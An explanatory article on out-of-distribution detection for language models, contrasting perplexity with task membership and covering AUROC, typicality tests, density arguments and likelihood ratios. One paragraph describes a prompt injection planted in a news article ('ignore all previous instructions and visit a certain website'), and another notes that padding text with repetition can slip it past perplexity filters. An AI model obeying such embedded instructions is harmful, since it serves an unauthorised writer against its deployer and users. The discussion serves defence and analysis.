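# Fluency and task membership: when a language model should trust its input

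## Two questions about one input

A language model assigns probabilities to text, and text with a high probability is easy for the model to predict. Most systems that run on language models also have a job, such as summarising news or answering a bank's customers. A text can be easy to predict but unrelated to that job, or part of the job but hard to predict. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising inputs from outside a system's job. Deep learning research on the problem grew quickly from around 2016, mostly with image classifiers. For text, the probability that a language model already computes seemed a natural score to use.

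In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news articles and then gave it other kinds of document, including casual chats. In such a chat, two friends might settle who will bring the cake on Saturday. If the spelling is correct and each line follows from the one before, a language model should have little trouble predicting the text. But the chat is not a news article, and training the summariser to turn BBC reports into single sentences gives no assurance that it will summarise the chat well.

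Fluency, in the technical sense, is how well a given model predicts a text. Task membership is whether the text belongs to the range of inputs that the system's makers built, trained or instructed it to handle. This chat is fluent, so a filter that rejects garbled text would let it through, but it falls outside the range of inputs the system is meant to handle.

Detectors for images have a similar weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs. Given a picture of an aeroplane, it may choose one of the two labels with great confidence because the picture happens to contain some feature that separates cats from dogs. Its confidence measures how strongly it favours one label over the other, so it can be high even when neither applies.

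### From tokens to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified vocabulary of four words, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

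The model learns these probabilities in pretraining. A training program runs it over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues the process on a smaller collection from one domain or task, such as BBC articles with their summaries. The pretraining text therefore still influences the fine-tuned model's predictions. One well-known pretraining collection, The Pile, includes film subtitles and chat data, and text of this kind helps explain how a model fine-tuned on news can also predict a chat well.

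To score a whole text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The product shrinks with every token, so a long text always looks less probable than its own first half. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative log probabilities in base 2 are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, which average 1.5 bits. Perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Natural logarithms with e in place of 2 give the same figure. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes perplexity as an "effective average branching factor". In this example, the model predicts as well as if it faced about 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step.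 A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1.

Perplexity depends on the model that computes it and on how that model's software splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split text the same way. Input perplexity scores the text a model receives, while output perplexity scores the text it writes in reply. The distinction matters because a model can write a very predictable summary of a document it has badly misread.

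Low perplexity also doesn't mean good prose. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, describes low perplexity as a sign of "text fluency", a common and mostly fair shorthand. But Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found that mere repetition raises a text's probability considerably. Useful information can lower it. Suppose a parcel company's customer writes ten ordinary tokens that average 2 bits each, for a perplexity of 4, and then adds a tracking number of ten random digits. If each digit is one token, no model can do better on average than giving each a probability of one in ten, which is about 3.3 bits. The perplexity of the whole message rises to 6.3, even though the tracking number, if anything, makes the message more clearly relevant to the company.

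The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists two uses for perplexity: judging how well a model has learned its training text, and judging how well new text matches the distribution of that training text. New text can match that distribution without belonging to the model's task. A general model is trained on a large slice of the web, which covers far more than any one task. Matching the training text and belonging to the task are easier to confuse with a fine-tuned model, because its latest training text was about the task, but its training text as a whole still includes the web.

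### What counts as the task

The task distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, that a system is meant to handle. Inputs drawn from it are in-distribution, and those from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). These definitions are hard to apply because people identify the task distribution with a training set, a written policy or the inputs users actually send, and these can differ.

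Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, counts any input that differs from the training set as OOD. This definition has the advantage of being checkable. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, instead counts an input as OOD if it lies outside the application domain and was not part of the original problem. For a general-purpose language model, the application domain is often defined only in a system prompt, the deployer's written instructions for the model's job. The inputs people actually send don't stay within either the training set or the system prompt. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a dataset is fixed in time while the world changes, so even a good training set gradually becomes less like what people send.

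Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the disagreements with a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the specification. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may never learn that sign if only a few training images contain it. The model may also fail to recognise a sign that both the specification and the data cover, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

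Language systems have the same problem. Arora and colleagues mention a dialogue system for booking flights that receives a request for meal vouchers, which falls outside its training categories. A manager at the airline might say that the assistant should handle such requests, and stranded passengers will make them either way. The opposite happened to the restaurant chain Chipotle. According to *Спеціально для програмістів*, published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), developers noticed in March 2026 that the chain's ordering assistant, Pepper, also answered programming questions. Those questions were part of its real traffic and within its abilities, but they had nothing to do with ordering food.

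For a deployed assistant, the written policy is the best standard for deciding which inputs belong to the task, because it is the only one of these standards that somebody adopted to define the job. The training set is better treated as evidence of where the system is likely to perform well, and the traffic as evidence of what the policy omits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, likewise recommends defining "distribution" to fit the application.

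Even with a policy, the boundary of a task remains unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the photographs stop belonging to the task. A single input may also not reveal its source, since a customer of any shop could ask "Where is my order?" Such overlap between the inside and outside distributions makes perfect detection impossible, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes.

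Outside inputs can be near OOD, meaning they resemble the task's own inputs, or far OOD, meaning they are plainly different. For the BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues count CNN and Daily Mail articles as near, and forum posts and chats as far. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a software library for building text classifiers, uses a finer scale. It runs from unfamiliar request types in a familiar category, through other categories in the same dataset and then a different dataset, to synthetic gibberish. This distance does not track fluency, since gibberish and the chat about the cake are both far from news, but the chat is easy to predict and gibberish is hard.

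### Four kinds of input

An input can be fluent or not, and it can belong to the task or not, which gives four cases. Suppose the parcel company has an assistant whose policy is to answer only questions about deliveries.

| | Belongs to the task | Does not belong to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | "My parcel was due on Tuesday. Where is it now?" Response: answer. | "Please write a cover letter for my application to a law firm." Response: decline, and explain what the assistant is for. |
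| Hard to predict | "parsel 4471 nt arived, neibor dosnt hav it" Response: answer, after confirming the number if there is doubt. | "qv lamp 77 ;; oxen thru dkf" Response: ask the sender to rephrase, and take no other action. |

A filter on input perplexity sorts messages by fluency (the rows), but the company needs them sorted by whether they belong to the task (the columns). A strict filter rejects the customer with the missing parcel, and the cover letter's fluency gives the filter no basis for blocking it at any setting. The people it rejects are likely to be typing in a second language, or on a phone in the rain. The filter has some use because it catches the line of noise, but noise is the easiest of the four cases and the one where a mistake does the least harm.

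The table treats two matters of degree as yes or no. Models differ in how much misspelling they can handle, and a large one trained on years of forum posts may cope very well with "parsel". Declining is also only one form of abstention, the general term for withholding an answer. The assistant could instead pass a doubtful message to a human employee, which takes a little of the company's time but keeps the customer.

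### What membership does not settle

An input can belong to the task and still get a wrong answer. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and compare it with the in-distribution domain. The two only partly overlap, so a monitor that looks only for foreign inputs misses errors on familiar-looking ones and rejects some foreign inputs that the model answers correctly. Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches.

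Results from Arora and colleagues show that perplexity can be a poor guide to whether a classifier will be accurate on unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on Yelp reviews of shops and restaurants. It was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% on film reviews. Yet when a language model fine-tuned on the same film reviews was given random pairs with one review of each kind, the Yelp review had the higher perplexity in almost 99 of 100 pairs. A second classifier was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on examples from a different domain, even though perplexity distinguished those examples slightly less well, in about 95 of 100 pairs.

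A foreign input guarantees an error in one case, when a classifier's list of labels does not include the right one. A system that writes free text has no such list, so the parcel assistant may well produce an excellent cover letter. The company may still not want it to, for reasons of cost or liability unrelated to its competence. Fluent output also does not prove that the content is correct. Jurafsky and Martin explain that pretraining rewards predictable, coherent text and contains nothing to enforce truth.

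Text can belong to a model's task without having the authority to instruct the model. A news article belongs to a news summariser's task even if its third paragraph tells the reader to ignore all previous instructions and visit a certain website. That paragraph is material for the summary, and whoever wrote it has no right to direct the system. The deployer does have that right, although a system prompt looks nothing like a news article. The two sources are hard to tell apart because the software joins the system prompt and the user's text into one string before the model processes them, and a sentence's topic and probability don't show whether its writer had the right to give instructions.

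Task membership is also different from presence in the training data. The two are easy to confuse because privacy researchers use "membership inference" to mean trying to find out whether a model trained on a particular text. As Guérin and colleagues note, researchers conventionally treat held-out test examples as in-distribution although the model has never trained on them. Likewise, a customer's new question about a parcel is a member even though it isn't in the training data. Conversely, a pretraining corpus contains many texts that have nothing to do with parcels. If the model has memorised one of them, such as a famous poem, that poem will have a very low perplexity but still be irrelevant.

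### Grading a detector

A detector scores each input, with higher scores meaning more foreign, and flags every input at or above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more outsiders but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of outsiders caught against the share of insiders wrongly flagged at every threshold, then measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen outsider scores higher than a randomly chosen insider, with ties counting half.

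Suppose a news summariser receives three articles and three chats. One detector measures each input's distance from known news articles, and another measures its perplexity.

| Text | Distance from known news | Input perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Article A | 2 | 12 |
| Article B | 3 | 18 |
| Article C | 5 | 31 |
| Chat D | 4 | 9 |
| Chat E | 7 | 14 |
| Chat F | 9 | 20 |

There are nine ways to pair a chat with an article. By distance, the chat scores higher in every pair except D with C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. By perplexity, the chat scores higher in only three pairs (F with A, F with B, and E with A), so the AUROC is 3/9, or 0.33.

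A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rate inputs from outside the task as more likely to belong than inputs from inside it. That happens here because the chats are easier to predict than the news. Reversing the perplexity score would raise the AUROC to 0.67, but this works only for someone who knows in advance what kind of outside input is coming. With output perplexity as the score, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.424 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.909 for stories from Reddit. Reversing that score would raise the AUROC for the articles to 0.576 but lower it for the stories to 0.091.

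AUROC also doesn't account for how rare outsiders are. When they are rare, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that can signal their own ignorance, recommends also using the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outsiders. Suppose the parcel company receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 have nothing to do with parcels, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. Those rates look respectable on an ROC curve, but the detector flags 990 genuine customer messages along with 90 outsiders, or eleven for every outsider.

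## Why a probable text may still come from outside the task

The idea of screening inputs by their probability is decades older than today's language models. In 1994, neural networks were hard to use in industry partly because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were one likely source of errors, so Christopher Bishop proposed measuring the novelty of each input in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He tested the procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

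Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe how density-based anomaly detection works. A separate model learns the density of the training data, meaning how much probability falls in each small region of possible inputs. The system accepts inputs whose density exceeds a threshold and treats the rest as outliers. An engineer might set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

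That setting fixes the false alarm rate at 5% but not the number of foreign inputs that pass, which depends on where those inputs fall. The training data contain no information about that. Bishop's test works if foreign inputs fall where the density is low, and for years many researchers expected them to.

### Foreign images with a higher probability

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this expectation on images. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, the image counterpart of average bits per token, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

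New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value, and house numbers only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap of 1.075 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The density of a typical house number was thus around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind Glow had trained on. Bishop's test would have accepted a typical house number at any density threshold that accepted a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

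Two other kinds of image model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, gave the same ordering as Glow. A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher probability to handwritten digits, at 1.833 bits for the digits and 2.958 for the clothing. Averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged, and stopping the training early would not have removed it. But the effect did not hold in both directions, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10.

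Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to how much the images vary. The two collections have roughly the same average image, but the pixel values of house numbers stay closer to it, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase. For comparison, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 has a log density of −x²/2 plus a constant at a point x. The first term averages −0.5 for data drawn from the curve and −0.25 for data with the same mean and half the variance. The narrower data score higher even though the model fits the wider data perfectly. Fading the photographs towards grey also raised their density, and images of a single flat colour scored best of all, at 0.589 bits.

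The mathematical part of this explanation uses a rough approximation and covers only a simplified version of Glow, though it correctly predicts which collections score higher in the other experiments. Something similar could happen with text. Newspaper prose is full of names, figures and subordinate clauses, so a model fine-tuned on it may well give a higher probability per token to a bedtime story in short, common words than to a news article.

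### Length

The images in each comparison were all the same size, but texts vary in length, which adds another source of error when raw probability is used to judge whether a text belongs to the task. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a text of 100 tokens has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A threshold between the two accepts the short text and rejects the long one, regardless of their content.

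*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, reports an example of this problem. They fine-tuned a language model on paragraph-length IMDB film reviews and used it to detect SST-2, a collection of one- or two-sentence extracts from film reviews. With total log probability as the score, the AUROC was close to 0, because the model rated practically every short SST-2 extract as more probable than the long reviews it had trained on. With perplexity, the AUROC was 0.969. If the two datasets had been swapped, total log probability would probably have looked like an excellent detector, but only because IMDB reviews are longer. Experiments on comparing two models confirm that the problem persists with larger models.

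### Typical sequences

Averaging removes the effect of length, but a text can still be too probable. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are about 17 trillion of them, with a total probability of 13%. About 94% of the time, 100 tosses give between 85 and 95 heads.

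Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would reasonably suspect that they came from a different coin. Bishop's test would accept the run at any threshold that allows it to accept some sequence, because no sequence is more probable.

Information theory has a name for the runs one should expect. A sequence x of N independent draws belongs to the typical set if

| −(1/N) × log p(x) − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin and H is the entropy, the average surprise per draw that the distribution itself implies. For this coin H is 0.47 bits per toss. A run of 100 heads has only 0.15 bits per toss, so with any small margin it falls outside the typical set. As N grows, the probability that a random sequence lands inside approaches 1, a result known as the asymptotic equipartition property. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalises the result to the perplexity of text from language models.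 A long text that is much easier to predict than a model's usual output is therefore unlikely to have come from that model. People's writing is a further step away, since models only approximate it. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) cites this mismatch as a reason not to generate text by sampling directly from a model's typical set.

One way to repair Bishop's test, based on the typical set, is to flag inputs that are too probable as well as too improbable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for batches of images. They estimated H by averaging over the training set, and chose ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out images of the same kind and measuring how far the batch averages were from H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images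 and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

The test also failed badly in some cases. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of the letter batches, even with 25 images per batch. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the expected value than that of new faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR-10 images would also have rejected the new faces.

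For text, a two-sided test on perplexity would catch the bedtime story if the story is much easier to predict than news, but it would accept a law-firm cover letter with about the same perplexity as a parcel enquiry. A typicality test still reduces each input to one number, and texts on any subject can have the same number.

Errors in the model also cause errors in the test. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, measured this with artificial data whose true distribution they knew, 20 well-separated clusters in 100 dimensions. They trained five models with the same mathematical form as the true distribution. Each model used only about 12 of its 20 clusters, and so spread probability over the empty space between the real ones. Only about 40% of the points the models generated were typical of the true distribution. A typicality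 test based on one of these models would thus accept a region of which about 60% is not typical of the true distribution. Laine and Tomlin propose training several models and rejecting whatever is atypical under any of them, which helps to the extent that the models' errors differ.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model would not guarantee detection of text from outside the task, because a density depends on how one chooses to describe the data.

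Suppose a machine cuts paper squares with sides anywhere from 0 to 10 centimetres, all equally likely. Described by side length, every square has the same probability density, 0.1 per centimetre. Described by area, a square with side s has density 0.1/(2s) per square centimetre, because an extra millimetre of side adds more area to a large square than to a small one. Squares with 1-centimetre sides then have nine times the density of squares with 9-centimetre sides. A detector that flags low density over area would therefore flag the large squares as anomalies, although only the description has changed.

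Changing coordinates from x to f(x) divides the density by the factor by which f stretches the space around x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can put the points in almost any order of density. One choice makes the density equal everywhere, so neither Bishop's test nor a typicality test can distinguish any two points. Another swaps the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

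Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely describe images in coordinates designed to defeat a detector, but they argue that ordinary coordinates are arbitrary too, since camera makers and image formats fix them for purposes unrelated to anomaly detection. They construct an image of mostly black pixels with a few white ones. The black pixels spread over many slightly different shades and the white ones hardly vary, so both have the same density. With a perfect density model, Bishop's test would pass the white pixels and flag one particular dark grey.

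The central proof does not apply directly to language, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. A text is a sequence of discrete tokens, so it has a probability rather than a density, and relabelling the tokens does not change that probability. But deciding which texts count as the same is still arbitrary. "Where is my parcel?" and "Where's my parcel?" are the same question, but a language model divides the probability of that question among these and every other wording. A request that people can phrase in many ways can therefore look rarer than one with a single stock phrase, even if customers make it more often.

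The way software splits text into tokens is also arbitrary. If two models both give a message a probability of 2⁻²⁴, the message has a perplexity of 8 under a model that splits it into 8 tokens and 4 under one that splits it into 12. The argument is therefore weaker for text. It is a reason to distrust absolute perplexity values, but it does not show that a perplexity detector has to fail.

Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. Le Lan and Dinh discuss a contemporary paper that attributes the house-number result to badly estimated models. That paper assumes that the two kinds of image never overlap, in which case a perfect model would give house numbers zero probability. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because any random noise in the pixels would make the two overlap. They recommend dividing the density by that of an explicit background distribution, which cancels the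 effect of the coordinates. Bishop's test already does this in a sense, with a background in which every possible input is equally likely. For text, that would mean treating a random string of characters as the alternative to a customer's message, but very few off-topic messages are random strings.

### Perplexity against classifier confidence

Arora and colleagues show in experiments how much these problems matter with real text. They divide the properties of an input into semantic and background features. Semantic features are relevant to the label a classifier has to choose, such as "beautifully" in a review to be marked positive or negative. Background features are unrelated to the label, such as "movie" in a film review or "book" in a book review. A background shift changes mainly the background features, as when a classifier of film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift introduces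 classes that the classifier never learned.

"Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them" compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. The first used the perplexity of each text under GPT-2, fine-tuned on the familiar dataset in each pair. The second used the confidence of RoBERTa, fine-tuned as a classifier on the same data. Confidence here means the probability RoBERTa assigned to its most likely label. Both models had just over 100 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

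The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so random guessing scores 50. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the classifier must judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Perplexity | Confidence | Classifier accuracy, familiar → foreign (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic shift* | | | | |
| News, 5 largest categories | News, other 36 categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
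| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other 10 classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| *Background shift* | | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 93.8 → 92.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 93.8 → 94.4 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | 95.5 → 89.2 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | 95.5 → 95.4 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | 98.2 → 88.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | 98.2 → 93.2 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | 90.1 → 67.5 |
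| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | 90.1 → 77.9 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | 75.1 → 82.0 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | 75.1 → 77.3 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | 84.8 → 80.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 84.8 → 76.5 |

Perplexity beat classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs and lost on both semantic ones. Background features are equally common under every label, so they cancel out when a classifier picks the most likely label, and its confidence hardly responds to them. Perplexity responds to every word, so the thousands of small differences that come with a new style or domain add up. But when HuffPost, the source of the news data, covers a new subject in its usual style, the few words that reveal the subject have little effect on perplexity because so many of the other words are the same as before.

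The comparison within the news data is the closest of the 14 to what a deployer would mean by task membership, because the house style stays constant and only the subject changes. The perplexity detector did poorly on it, with an AUROC of 60.2. At a threshold that caught 95% of the articles from other categories, it also flagged 88.5% of the articles from the five familiar categories.

Even the good results can be less useful than they look. For Yelp reviews against IMDB, the AUROC was 77.9, but catching 95% of the Yelp reviews meant wrongly flagging 70.2% of the film reviews. The words also often contained much more evidence than perplexity captured. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from examples of both the familiar and the foreign text. It scored at least 96.7 on every background pair, including MNLI against RTE, where perplexity scored 68.0. A developer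 who already has samples of the unwanted text should probably train a classifier on them.

That last pair is also the only background shift on which confidence beat perplexity. MNLI draws on ten genres, from fiction to telephone conversations, and a model fine-tuned on such a mixture probably has lower perplexity on another dataset than one fine-tuned on narrower data. Comparisons between single genres within MNLI show a similar asymmetry. With fiction as the familiar genre, perplexity detected articles from the magazine Slate with an AUROC of 81.6, but with Slate as the familiar genre, it detected fiction with an AUROC of only 60.6.

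The accuracy results suggest that a detector may not need to catch all foreign text. In three of the background pairs, the classifier was more accurate on the foreign text than on text from its own domain, and in a fourth it lost a tenth of a point. Confidence scored close to 50 as a detector on several of these pairs, but this is only partly a failure, because high confidence is justified when the classifier is right about foreign text. A system that abstained on all such text would mostly have discarded correct answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that making the model work across domains may be better than detecting such shifts.

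They deliberately left out one kind of foreign input, text meant for an entirely different task, arguing that users generally know what a system is for. That was reasonable for classifiers in 2021, but it fits less well with an assistant that offers an open text box. For example, people asked Chipotle's ordering assistant programming questions.

### Repetition turns the score backwards

Arora and colleagues also tested the perplexity detector on collections that other researchers had designed to expose classifiers' weaknesses. One collection adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of MNLI examples. With these as the foreign text, the detector's AUROC fell to 19.6. In another, the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite. The AUROC was 4.5, which means that the artificial example had lower perplexity than the genuine one in more than 95 of 100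 random pairs.

Copying probably explains the low perplexity. Suppose the first sentence has ten tokens, each with a surprisal of 5 bits. The second repeats nine of them, at perhaps half a bit each because the model has just seen them, and changes one, which has a surprisal of 10 bits. The 20 tokens average about 3.2 bits, for a perplexity of 9. If the second sentence had been new and as hard to predict as the first, the average would have been 5 bits and the perplexity 32. The changed word reverses the meaning but adds only 10 of the 64.5 bits in total.

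A score of 4.5 separates the two groups almost as well as 95.5 would, so a two-sided test might catch many of these examples. It would help little with smaller changes. Adding "and true is true" once gave 42.4, and misspelling one word gave 43.9, both somewhat worse than guessing. The misspelling result is odd because an error ought to raise perplexity, and the paper does not explain it. Overlap between sentences also does not always lower the score. On HANS, a set of heavily overlapping sentence pairs built from templates, perplexity scored 98.3, presumably because the templates read so unlike MNLI.

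Arora and colleagues point out that an attacker could use repetition to get text from outside the task past a filter that rejects high-perplexity text. The attacker could pad the text with a repeated phrase without knowing anything about the model.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

Averaging hides the decisive word in those examples, and a recent theorem shows that it can hide a wrong answer completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026, ICML) studies a simple task in which a model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and must copy the string.

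The proof begins with a long string that the model copies correctly and confidently, say all zeros. Flipping one bit gives a second string. An earlier theorem applies to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It shows that if two inputs of equal length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost the same. One bit is a small enough fraction of a long enough string, so the model wrongly writes all zeros for the second string too.

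Suppose that in the correct copy of the second string, the model gives each zero a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit only 0.001. The flipped bit adds about 10 bits of surprise. Perplexity averages surprise over the whole string, so it is 1.07 for a string of 100 and 1.008 for a string of 1,000, compared with 1.001 for the string that the model copies correctly. The difference disappears as the strings get longer. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty at every length, the log perplexity on the failed copies approaches zero, the best possible value.

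The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it, and it represents positions in a way that satisfies a technical condition called compactness. Most methods in common use do.
- It always writes its most probable next token. A weaker version covers random sampling, provided the model is confident enough that a stray error anywhere in the string is unlikely.
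- It copies some string correctly at every length, with its confidence in each bit staying above a fixed level over one half.
- The strings are long enough, and the theorem does not say how long that is for any particular model.

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer of their own and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google. They compared a string of all zeros with a string of zeros ending in a one. In both models, as the strings grew, the probability of correctly copying the string ending in a one fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of its reply too early.

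The theorem concerns wrong answers rather than task membership, since both strings belong to the copying task. Its perplexity is that of the correct reply, not of the input, which Bishop's test would use, or of the model's actual reply. The theorem also proves that bad cases exist without estimating how often users would meet one. The same averaging applies to detection, where a short foreign passage barely changes the perplexity of a long document. If 20 tokens of a 1,000-token document come from a foreign passage and average 8 bits each, while the other 980 average 3, the passage raises the document's perplexity only from 8 to about 8.6.

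The same paper also shows that choosing the model with lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. A model that is right 80% of the time, and always 80% confident, has a perplexity of 1.65 on the correct answers. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a perplexity of 2.01, because its mistakes raise perplexity so much. To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained a transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of familiar length, lower log perplexity went with higher accuracy, at a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity went with lower accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

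### Where perplexity works

Perplexity is a good test for foreign text when the model has been fine-tuned on one narrow kind of text, the foreign text comes from a different domain or style, and the foreign text is harder to predict than the familiar kind. Arora and colleagues obtained AUROCs of about 95 to 99 in such cases, using small models and no examples of the foreign text. Transcripts of telephone conversations, which differ from edited prose in almost every sentence, were easy to distinguish from every other genre they tried, with AUROCs of 83 to 93.

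This test works better on streams of text than on single messages. In the image experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues, batches of ten showed a shift that was often hidden in pairs, because individual variation averages out. A parcel company could track the average perplexity of each day's messages and investigate any sustained rise or fall. A rise might mean that customers in a new country have started writing in, and a fall that a bot is sending the same complaint a thousand times. A single request for a cover letter would not show up in the average.

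## Comparing a specialised model with a general one

A text can have low perplexity under a company's own model because it resembles the company's usual messages, or because almost any language model would find it easy. One model's score can't separate these two cases, but a second model can help. Suppose the parcel company has a general model that learned from the web, and a specialised model that began as a copy of it and then learned from past customer messages. If the specialised model predicts a new message much better than the general one does, the message probably resembles those past messages. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

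LR(x) = p_specialised(x) / p_general(x)

Dividing the specialised model's probability for a text x by the general model's gives a ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence that x belongs to the task, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it doesn't. Both models may give a request for a cover letter a high probability, but fine-tuning moved the specialised model's probability towards questions about parcels, so the general model should give the request a slightly higher probability.

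### Why a ratio

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a text must have come from one of two known sources, no test does better than a threshold on the ratio of its probabilities under the two. Flagging a text adds false alarms in proportion to how often the task produces it, and catches outsiders in proportion to how often the foreign source produces it. With a fixed limit on false alarms, a test therefore catches the most outsiders by flagging the texts whose probability under the foreign source is highest relative to their probability under the task.

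Suppose two messages each make up 1% of genuine customer messages, but one makes up 0.1% of foreign messages and the other 20%. Flagging either adds one percentage point to the false alarm rate, but flagging the second catches 200 times as many foreign messages. The best detector therefore flags the texts with the highest ratio of foreign probability to task probability first, and stops when it reaches the false alarm rate its owner will accept. Replacing a flagged text with an unflagged one that adds as many false alarms cannot catch more foreign messages.

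The result holds at every false alarm rate, so the ratio also has the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. They distinguish finding outliers from deciding which of two sources produced a text, two problems that researchers often treat as one. A single model's probability is a reasonable way to find outliers, which are improbable texts. But a text from another source need not be an outlier, and deciding between two sources requires a description of both. Bishop's test is the special case in which the foreign source is equally likely to produce any input, so the ratio is proportional to the plain density.

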